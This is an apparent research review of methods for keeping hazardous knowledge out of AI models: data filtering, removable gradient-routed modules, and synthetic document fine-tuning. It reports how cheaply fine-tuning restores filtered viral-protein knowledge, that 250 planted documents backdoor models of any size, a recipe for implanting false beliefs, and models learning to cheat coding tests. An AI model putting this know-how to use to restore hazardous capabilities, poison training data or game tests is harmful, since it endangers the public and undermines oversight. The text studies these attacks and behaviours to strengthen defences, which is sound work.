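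Filtering raised loss on viral proteins at every model size, and by more with each increase in size. Loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008, compared with 0.36 to 0.44 on the viral group the team used to measure recovery in the 650-million-parameter model. In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the damage. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions about mutations had become worse.

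In the mutation tests, filtering blocked most of the benefit of size on viral proteins, but the larger filtered model still predicted the effects of viral mutations better than the smaller one. The score is a correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, it rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for the filtered models.

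Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. Performance recovered almost completely at every model size. For the largest model, this took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, at most about 0.4% of the compute used for pretraining. They price that at $47 to $79.

This conflicts with the *Deep Ignorance* result less than it seems to. The 3-billion-parameter protein model needed roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to recover, or 0.25% to 0.4% of its pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million tokens, under 0.06% of theirs, so these results don't show how their models would fare under an attack of the same relative size. Such an attack would also be inexpensive, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the original 10,000-step runs would cost about $50.

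Finding the text may be the harder part of restoring filtered knowledge. Most viral protein sequences are public, so the protein study leaves out the cost of collecting them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that assembling good training documents to restore knowledge of biological weapons would require expert help and could cost tens of thousands of dollars. If so, filtering would protect a model mainly where the missing data is scarce.

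The two studies that measured recovery at several model sizes appear to show opposite trends. Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining data to recover in the medical experiment, but a larger share in the protein experiment. This is partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, with the largest getting about 30 times as much as the smallest, so the share could fall even if the number of tokens rose. The protein models all saw the same 315 billion tokens.

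The compute needed to restore the protein models rose steeply with size, from under 0.5 × 10¹⁸ operations at 150 million parameters to more than 4 × 10¹⁸ at 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But the estimated ranges for the number of tokens overlap between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, so most or all of the last increase could come from the extra compute each token takes in a larger model. If the number of tokens stayed level beyond 3 billion parameters, restoring a model with 300 billion would cost 100 times as much as restoring one with 3 billion, or less than $8,000. The trend is also uncertain because each size had only one training run per filter.

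### The examples a filter misses

Larger models learn more from each example and train on more text, so the hazardous documents that a filter misses might eventually be enough to teach them what the filter was meant to remove. The best evidence for this comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behavior.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using planted documents to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents worked even in the largest model, where they made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

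If the same held for hazardous knowledge, filters would have to improve as fast as datasets grow. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is hazardous. A corpus of a billion documents then contains 100,000 hazardous ones, and a filter must miss fewer than 0.25% of them to leave fewer than 250. With ten billion documents, it must miss fewer than 0.025%.

However, the attacker designed all the planted documents to teach one simple association. Virology consists of thousands of separate facts, and the documents a filter misses will cover them unevenly. Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviors and leave open whether complex ones need more examples. Their result makes it plausible that a large model could learn an individual fact from a few hundred missed documents, but doesn't show that it could learn a whole field that way.

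Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labeling errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels, in models of up to 521 million parameters. The first small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less. They found that a poor classifier could still work if the developer used a low threshold and discarded a large share of the text, because a big enough model can learn the wanted subjects from what remains. Discarding that much text also raised the loss on everything else. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, which suggests that even limited exposure to the unwanted text has a lasting effect.

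Their main experiment answers the objection better. The classifier made errors there too, and the training data grew about 30-fold from the smallest model to the largest. The number of missed medical tokens must have grown by roughly the same factor, yet the slowdown increased. So missed examples did not reverse the relative benefit of filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They may well be one reason the filtered models' absolute loss kept falling.

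Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse in larger models that can learn a dangerous skill from a few examples. Labeling may also become harder at the frontier. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but a developer training the most capable model of its time has no stronger model to get labels from. Roland and colleagues report that filtering does much worse than their removable modules when only some of the unwanted data is labeled.

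### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none specified what or how much the company had removed, what method it had used, or how it had judged the result.

Anthropic published one experiment in more detail that August. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch on the rest. (This is not the Chen team that studied degenerate knowledge neurons.) Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general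 knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

These results are hard to apply to a deployed system. Anthropic gives the model's size only as "medium", and the model knew little about the subject even without filtering, scoring 33.7%. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge. They also found that a good classifier does not always make a good filter. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognizing harmful text in a synthetic test, but using it as a second check on documents flagged by a smaller classifier produced a model with slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that the synthetic documents were too unlike real ones.

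A member of Anthropic's safeguards staff has since explained why the company decided against filtering as a defense against chemical and biological weapons. Narrow filters had little effect on what its models could do, and broad ones would probably have removed too much useful science. The staff member gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the filters were. The narrow filters' small effect is at least compatible with the medical experiment, since a large slowdown can still leave a frontier model with considerable knowledge.

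Developers of frontier language models mostly rely on filtering at the time of use, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. This filtering offers no protection once anyone can download the weights, and Epoch AI found that developers release the weights of about 23% of biological AI models. Some developers of these open models have filtered the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other organisms with complex cells, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. But Scale AI reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of models like Evo 2 and that common techniques can recover it. Among the biological models it counted that are not frontier language models, Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4%.

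## Confining knowledge to removable parts of the network

Data filtering discards hazardous text, so even a vetted virologist can't use what the model would have learned from it. Gradient routing keeps the text but controls where the model stores what it learns. Before training, the developer sets aside a small group of weights for a subject. During training, text labeled with that subject changes mainly those weights, which the developer can later delete or switch off. The developer therefore doesn't have to search the finished model for where it stores a fact, as someone editing it would. Boglioni and colleagues used a similar rule to control where their models stored details about invented people.

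### Labels that decide which weights learn

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. For each text, an ordinary training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change for every weight. Gradient routing first multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text's label. In the simplest form,

new weights = old weights − learning rate × mask × gradient,

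where the mask is 1 for weights that the text may change and 0 for the rest. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. They added neurons, used gradient routing to direct learning from words in those stories to the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. When every forest story was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data withstood retraining best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, although the model also got worse at other stories.

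A method based on labels can still work when some labels are missing. Suppose a model needs 10 units of support to predict a virology term, and both removable and shared weights can contribute. Labeled texts have already trained the removable weights to supply 8. When the model then trains on an unlabeled virology text, both groups can change, but only 2 units are missing. If both groups learn at the same rate, each adds 1, so deleting the removable weights leaves 1 unit. If virology texts had instead been filtered out of the training data and the filter had missed this one, the shared weights would have had to learn all 10.

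Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They did not see it in DEMix, an older design in which only one subject's module is active at a time. That fits the explanation, because a module that is switched off can't reduce the error on an unlabeled text.

Absorption can also extend to related words. In a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, that number was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

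Their largest test, on a model with 700 million parameters, isolated the knowledge less cleanly. They routed 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion damaged the whole model. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two biology papers, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on the papers and 0.03 above it on web text. Some virology knowledge seemed to be missing, but the difference was small.

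### Measuring what leaks into the rest of the network

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking). It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Removable weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted subject | Active, and learn | Active, but do not learn |
| Unlabeled | Active, and learn | Active, and learn |
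| Labeled as safe | Switched off | Active, and learn |

During training on safe text, the rest of the network learns to work without the removable part. This should prevent the kind of damage that deletion caused in the 700-million-parameter model.

To test the method, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove their knowledge of Spanish. In each layer of the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, the removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabeled and measured leakage, meaning how much of it the weights outside the removable part learned.

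They needed a scale for this, so they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. One SGTM model had seen 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its loss matched that of an ordinary model that had seen 965,000, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from every missed token in the ordinary way.

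Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, regardless of what share of the Spanish was unlabeled. In the largest model, leakage was between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. Leakage fell even though the removable part made up a smaller share of the larger models, since it had the same number of heads and neurons per layer in every model.

However, leakage is a ratio, and the larger models are also trained on more text. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the amount of unlabeled Spanish grows eightfold over this range. The amount that leaks, which matters more than the ratio for a hazardous subject, therefore falls only if the ratio drops by more than a factor of eight.

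### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned each article to one subject, and biology articles contained 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology, so the labels were imperfect even without deliberately added errors.

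They compared SGTM with a filter that dropped biology articles and a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each method's loss. A high figure means poor performance, which is the aim for biology but undesirable in other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
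| Biology filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter did. The filtered models beat the ordinary model on general knowledge because they spent the same compute on a larger share of general text. SGTM did slightly worse than the ordinary model, and even 5% of a frontier training run is expensive.

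SGTM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. The SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million biology tokens to match the ordinary model's loss on biology, compared with 85 million for the biology-filtered model and 13 million for the RMU model. SGTM's slightly poorer general performance might have slowed its relearning, so Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to equalize general performance. SGTM still took about as long to relearn as the biology-filtered model.

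A developer might want to keep the removable weights for trusted users, but with the settings that removed biology best, even the full model performed on biology like an ordinary one trained with 85% less compute. With looser masking, the full model performed like one trained with 30% less compute, and deleting the removable weights still reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 88% less.

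### A module for each subject

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) for developers who want to offer different knowledge to different users. It adds extra neurons to the MLP in every layer, in one small module per subject. The output becomes

core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …,

where core is the ordinary MLP, E₁ and E₂ are modules, and each m is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 if not.

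On virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module learns from every batch, but the core learns from only 30% of them in the smallest experiment and 50% in the larger ones. If the core never learned from these batches, it would contain less virology, but it would also miss what it could learn from them about language in general. On general text, the core always learns, and the training program sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works with or without it.

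The researchers report performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model of the same size did 60% of the way through training. The ratio is roughly the inverse of the compute slowdown.

They first trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories about 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. In one test, the model continued a story about a boy named Samuel who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. Samuel found a small alien with big round eyes when the alien module was on, and saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

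The table compares GRAM with filtering and two other methods, LoRA and MaxEnt. For LoRA, the researchers trained a core model on general stories, froze it, and then trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on unwanted text.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
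|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even filtering did no better than a ratio of 0.77. Stories about aliens use mostly the same language as other stories, so a model can predict them fairly well without having been trained on any. GRAM came within 0.03 of filtering on every measure, while relearning restored nearly everything that MaxEnt had suppressed.

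The researchers then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialized code. As before, GRAM and LoRA worked nearly as well as filtering, even after relearning, which undid most of MaxEnt's effect. Filtering required a separate training run for each of five versions of the model, while a single GRAM run produced all five, and the GRAM model's four switches allow 16 combinations.

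LoRA did nearly as well with a simpler procedure, in which a company could filter its data, train as usual and add adapters for trusted users later. Roland and colleagues point out that their experiment suited LoRA because each adapter had little to learn. GRAM did better than LoRA when they switched on all four subjects together. GRAM's virology performance stayed the same, while the LoRA adapters interfered with each other and made the model worse at everything.

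### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, giving larger models proportionally more text and keeping the four subjects at 1% of the general data. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size. Both stayed close to the ordinary model on general text but fell further behind it on the removed subjects as models grew.

The researchers suggest that a small model improves on virology papers mainly by learning English and the style of scientific writing, which it could also learn from general text. A larger model already knows those things, so more of its improvement comes from learning virology itself, which requires virology text. If so, the widening gap comes from what ordinary models learn at larger sizes and has little to do with the modules. This would explain why the gap widens with filtering, LoRA and GRAM.

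Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The gap was also modest at 200 million parameters, the one size for which they give exact figures. GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was about 0.7 there, a 1.4-fold slowdown. But the ordinary GRAM baseline had seen very little text on the four subjects, which limited how large the gap could be. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown for medicine isn't directly comparable, because it came from a larger model and a different way of measuring.

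Relearning also restored less knowledge in larger models, partly because the test used half a million tokens at every size. That was about a fifth of the virology text in the full training data for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker trying to restore a larger model's knowledge would probably use more tokens.

The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how their program combined gradients, which let the modules learn more from their own subjects. A separate test at 200 million parameters suggests the change had almost no effect on removed subjects, so it probably doesn't explain the widening gap.

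### When half the labels are missing

GRAM showed its clearest advantage over filtering when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data for models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled text as general, while GRAM switched on every module and trained all the weights on it. Afterward, the compute ratio on removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99.

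Absorption would predict this result, though the researchers have not tested that explanation directly. They also had to shrink each module from about 10% of the ordinary MLP's width to 1.25% to get the result, so a developer with imperfect labels can't simply reuse the settings that worked with perfect ones.

The missing labels were random, which is probably an easy case. If half the virology papers have no label, the other half still cover the same topics in the same style. A real classifier makes more consistent mistakes. It might label journal articles but miss laboratory protocols on web forums, so the virology module would never learn from a labeled protocol. The California experiment suggests that absorption can extend to some related text, but it doesn't show how far.

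*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) comes closer to this problem. Its experiments use monitors with systematic blind spots and route learning into adapters on frozen, pretrained models. These models are also larger than GRAM's, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. But the experiments target behaviors learned in later training rather than knowledge from pretraining.

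### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place from the start of pretraining, so they can't help with existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. Its method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, moves hazardous knowledge into them and then deletes them.

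The new experts start as copies of the existing experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text. The originals stay, with their weights scaled to between 30% and 70% of their previous values. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text passes only through the old ones. Additional loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. For biology, this took about 270 million tokens in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. That is about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/600 of the operations needed to pretrain the largest GRAM model.

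Deleting the new experts removes only part of the knowledge, so Jin and colleagues applied RMU to what was left. They also tested how well the removal held up after 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training that excluded life-science material. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Stage | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
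| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Then instruction training without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Or instruction training with the new experts restored, then deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| For comparison: RMU alone, then instruction training | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

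In Qwen3.5, putting the experts back after RMU raised accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, so a developer could offer a full version to approved users. The version without them scored 77.2% on MMLU, 3 points below the full version and 5 below the original model. Much of the loss was in biology and health subjects. In a control test on Intern-S2, deleting eight randomly chosen original experts per layer instead of the new ones left its biology score almost unchanged.

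REX lasted best when the new experts were present during instruction training. Jin and colleagues explain that the router keeps sending hazardous text to those experts, so whatever the model relearns disappears when the developer deletes them again. But someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the deleted experts, so the results for training without them better indicate what a downloader could recover.

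In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, that training returned accuracy almost exactly to its level before RMU. The training data contained no life-science material, so it probably taught the models little biology. The simplest explanation is that ordinary training undid RMU, as in earlier experiments, but did not undo the deletion. If so, the lasting effect in these two models is a drop in accuracy from about 83% to 64%, a loss of roughly a third of their accuracy above chance. An attacker who trained the models on biology papers would probably recover more of the lost accuracy.

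This is still an advance for models that already exist. It shows that a developer can move some of the knowledge learned in pretraining into removable parts at moderate cost, in models much larger than those used for SGTM and GRAM. It also shows how much knowledge stays in the rest of the network when separation begins after pretraining.

### Instruction training and production use

A pretrained model only continues text, so companies train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Nobody has published a test of whether GRAM's separation survives this further training, and Roland and colleagues list this as an open question. Instruction data that touches on virology could teach the core some of what pretraining kept out of it. The REX experiments partly answer the question for a different design. Instruction training raised the biology scores of the public versions by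 8 to 25 percentage points, even with the new experts in place.

Roland and colleagues also measured only how well models predict text, not whether they can answer questions or help with a task. They have not tested whether the trends continue at frontier scale.

According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company does not use GRAM in any of its production models and may never do so. Anthropic also warns that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. In that case, better labels and larger modules would not help, because the same weights would have to serve both uses.

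## Implanting false beliefs in large models with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning changes what a finished model treats as true by training it on more text, whereas filtering and removable modules work best when a developer plans for them before pretraining. One language model writes thousands of documents that take a false claim for granted, and the model to be edited trains on them as if they were ordinary web pages. Researchers have edited Claude and GPT models this way, as well as open models with 1 billion to about a trillion parameters, so tests of this method come closer to production systems than tests of the editing methods described earlier.

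"Belief" here means only that a model consistently behaves in accordance with a claim, as defined in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025).

### From one false claim to 40,000 documents

Suppose the aim is to make a model treat 450°F, instead of 350°F, as the normal oven temperature for cakes. Wang and colleagues begin with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. For the cakes, it might explain why professional bakers prefer a very hot oven, and it adds other bad advice, such as using frozen butter. The researchers then reduce the description to a list of key facts.

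For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of documents that might mention it, such as a baking textbook or a newspaper's food page. For each kind, it generates more specific ideas, such as a textbook chapter on how crusts brown, and writes several documents for each idea. Finally, it revises the documents to remove contradictions and unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]".

The long description keeps the documents consistent with each other. If it said only that cakes bake at 450°F, a reader would wonder why they don't burn, and different documents might give different answers. ROME and MEMIT, by contrast, change a single association without editing the facts that follow from it.

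Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, applied this recipe to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each claim, they trained a LoRA adapter, instead of all the weights, on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each (about 20 million tokens), mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a short tag that did not count toward the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

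Training on the synthetic documents takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. This is roughly a millionth of the compute used to pretrain Qwen2.5-72B. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim, so at the same price, documents for the 10,000 facts that MEMIT wrote into GPT-J would cost $800,000. More plausible claims need fewer documents, since training usually began to implant them at somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

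### Testing how deep the belief goes

A model that answers "450°F" when asked for the temperature may only be repeating a phrase. Slocum and colleagues therefore implanted 24 false claims and tested whether the model used them in other tasks, maintained them when challenged, and represented them internally like true statements. They compared synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For the prompting comparison, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts per claim and kept the best.

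For the cake claim, one task was to write code for a smart oven. Others were to answer questions about safety rules in a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. A second model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth, and ambiguous answers did not count. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, except with the least plausible claims.

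When challenged, models trained on synthetic documents mostly defended the false claim, sometimes citing details from the invented background, while prompted models often gave it up. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim. In a third, Claude argued against the claim for four turns.

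How well the documents worked depended heavily on the claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | Result with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Survived challenges, and a strict probe could not tell it from a true statement |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Survived challenges, and three of five such claims evaded the strict probe |
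| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly survived challenges, but the strict probe detected it |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often affected answers, but broke down more easily under scrutiny, and the strict probe detected it |

The original model already treated many of the false versions of recent events as plausible, which makes the success with them less impressive. An implanted belief can also be uneven. The model edited with the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

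A developer can also measure plausibility in advance. The probability the unedited model gave the false answer on multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in success on most of the tests. This is only a rough guide, since it is based on 24 claims, but it requires no training and works on a model of any size.

### What the probes and the AlphaEdit comparison can show

Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of probe to look for internal evidence of belief. They trained the first on ordinary true and false statements, and it classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it gave the same result for prompted models, which stopped asserting those claims when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a deep belief.

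The researchers used the stricter probe to look for any direction in the model's internal states that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama-3.1-8B and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and used it to classify the last. The table above gives the results. Detecting an implanted falsehood doesn't prove that the model represents it as false, because the probe could be picking up quirks of the synthetic documents, such as an unusual number of words expressing surprise. The test also used a much smaller model than the other experiments.

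AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others, and making many more edits per claim did not help. But the experiment showed that this kind of editor can run on a 70-billion-parameter model, which Yang and colleagues had considered impractical.

AlphaEdit's failure here is weak evidence about whether the method scales. AlphaEdit links a subject to a new object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each long description into single sentences of that form. Sentences with enough context to stand alone made the key that AlphaEdit uses to recognize the subject less distinct, while shorter ones lost their connection to the rest of the story. The failure may therefore come from the kind of claim rather than the size of the model. Slocum and colleagues compared model sizes only for synthetic documents.

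### Larger models and longer reasoning

Wang and colleagues implanted egregiously false claims in Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that belief in them stayed roughly constant as model ability increased. They also tested a series of models with the same architecture and training data that differed only in size, which isolates the effect of size better than most comparisons in editing research. On the two tests that made the model choose between the true and the false version, belief in the false version stayed level or rose with size.

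Slocum and colleagues found the same pattern with six false claims in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. At every size, the models' answers to open questions reflected the false claims at close to the maximum rate. When the models had to choose between descriptions of the false world and the real one, larger models chose the false one more often. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the method worked best on the largest model. They suggest that larger models generalize better from a small amount of fine-tuning data.

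This is among the most encouraging evidence of transfer for any editing method, but it covers only part of what makes a belief deep. The size comparisons used direct questions and choices between two versions, but not debates, practical tasks or probes, and their most capable models date from 2024 and 2025. Slocum and colleagues also developed their recipe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which then had the highest scores, so some of the rise in scores within the Llama family may reflect tuning of the recipe to that model.

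A model that reasons before it answers has more chances to notice a contradiction. One experiment tested this by implanting six claims in Qwen3-32B and making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, in four ways. None of the four consistently weakened the model's belief in the claims. In one transcript about cakes, the model mentioned that 350°F is common advice but settled on the implanted 450°F. It switched between the implanted claim and the true one during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and it switched in both directions.

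The model only repeated itself beyond 1,200 tokens, so the experiment can't show what happens when a system reasons productively for much longer. Slocum and colleagues point out that current training may not teach models to question what they already believe. Training them to do so might make implanted beliefs less stable.

More capable models might also recognize the documents as fake, but this alone may not stop them from believing the claims. Llama-3.3-70B rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written and still came to believe the claims. Adding a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and false weakened belief only for egregious claims. However, training on chats that instructed the model to pretend a claim was true did not make it believe the claim. The method could fail in the same way if a future model treated the documents as role-play without being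 told to.

### Why ordinary training might carry over better

A closed-form edit relies on several assumptions about a particular model. The editor has to pick the right layer and token, the key has to identify the subject, and the matrix C has to represent everything worth protecting. Any of these assumptions can fail when the model changes. UltraEdit, for example, lost most of its efficacy because the choice of layers to edit had not been adjusted for the network's depth. Training on synthetic documents avoids these assumptions, because gradient descent finds the changes that make the documents more probable in whatever network is being trained.

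The small size of a closed-form edit does not seem to be the problem. ROME makes a rank-one update, the simplest kind, to a single matrix. Slocum and colleagues found that LoRA adapters restricted to rank-one updates could also implant beliefs reliably, although they needed ten passes through the documents instead of one. The two methods differ in how they find the change and in how many contexts the change has to work in.

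The variety of the training text matters a great deal. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on a single prompt for each fact, the larger models did worse on rephrased questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions were used to generate them. More variety made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones, such as the question about the bakery's maintenance budget. A larger model can easily memorize one sentence, but it can't fit thousands of different documents by memorizing a single wording.

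Wang and colleagues found that a model learned real news from after its training cutoff about as well from synthetic documents as from genuine articles with the same number of tokens. This is another reason to think that training on synthetic documents resembles normal learning.

Even so, training a model briefly on documents at the end differs from pretraining. The original model learned about 350°F from countless recipes, and it sees the new documents only after it has learned to hold a conversation. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b scored lower on general benchmarks after this training, and that between 2% and 10% of the larger model's answers could trail off into gibberish. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, had almost none of these problems.

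Their main difficulty was that models could recall an implanted fact when asked but did not use it in a task. For example, a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how the model rewrites a web service, but a document about that exact kind of rewriting would. They got better results by dropping the tag and sometimes the web pages, which both keep a model from raising the claim everywhere. A developer may therefore have to trade generalization against locality, as with other editing methods.

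### Later training and the sense of what is real

A stricter test of a belief is whether it affects what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) applied this test to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Models that learn to cheat on coding exercises, by passing the tests without solving the problem, can become dishonest or harmful in unrelated situations. Telling the model in its training prompts that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny examined whether training the model on synthetic documents beforehand could also prevent it.

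They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The belief was deep by the usual measures, since the model expressed it in related contexts and maintained it in debate. They then trained the model on exercises with faulty tests, which it learned to pass by cheating. Runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined score for misaligned behavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. The documents had apparently increased misaligned behavior, whereas the prompt worked as intended.

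In a control experiment, a model trained on documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did adopt those views once it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but have unpredictable effects when they must override an existing one. Replacing 350°F with 450°F is also an override, but it changes a fact about ovens rather than a judgment about whether cheating is acceptable, and nobody has shown that factual edits fail in the same way. In an earlier and easier test, Wang and colleagues found that further training on mathematics did not weaken the implanted claims.

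In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked Qwen3-8B models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about one false claim lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, although their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

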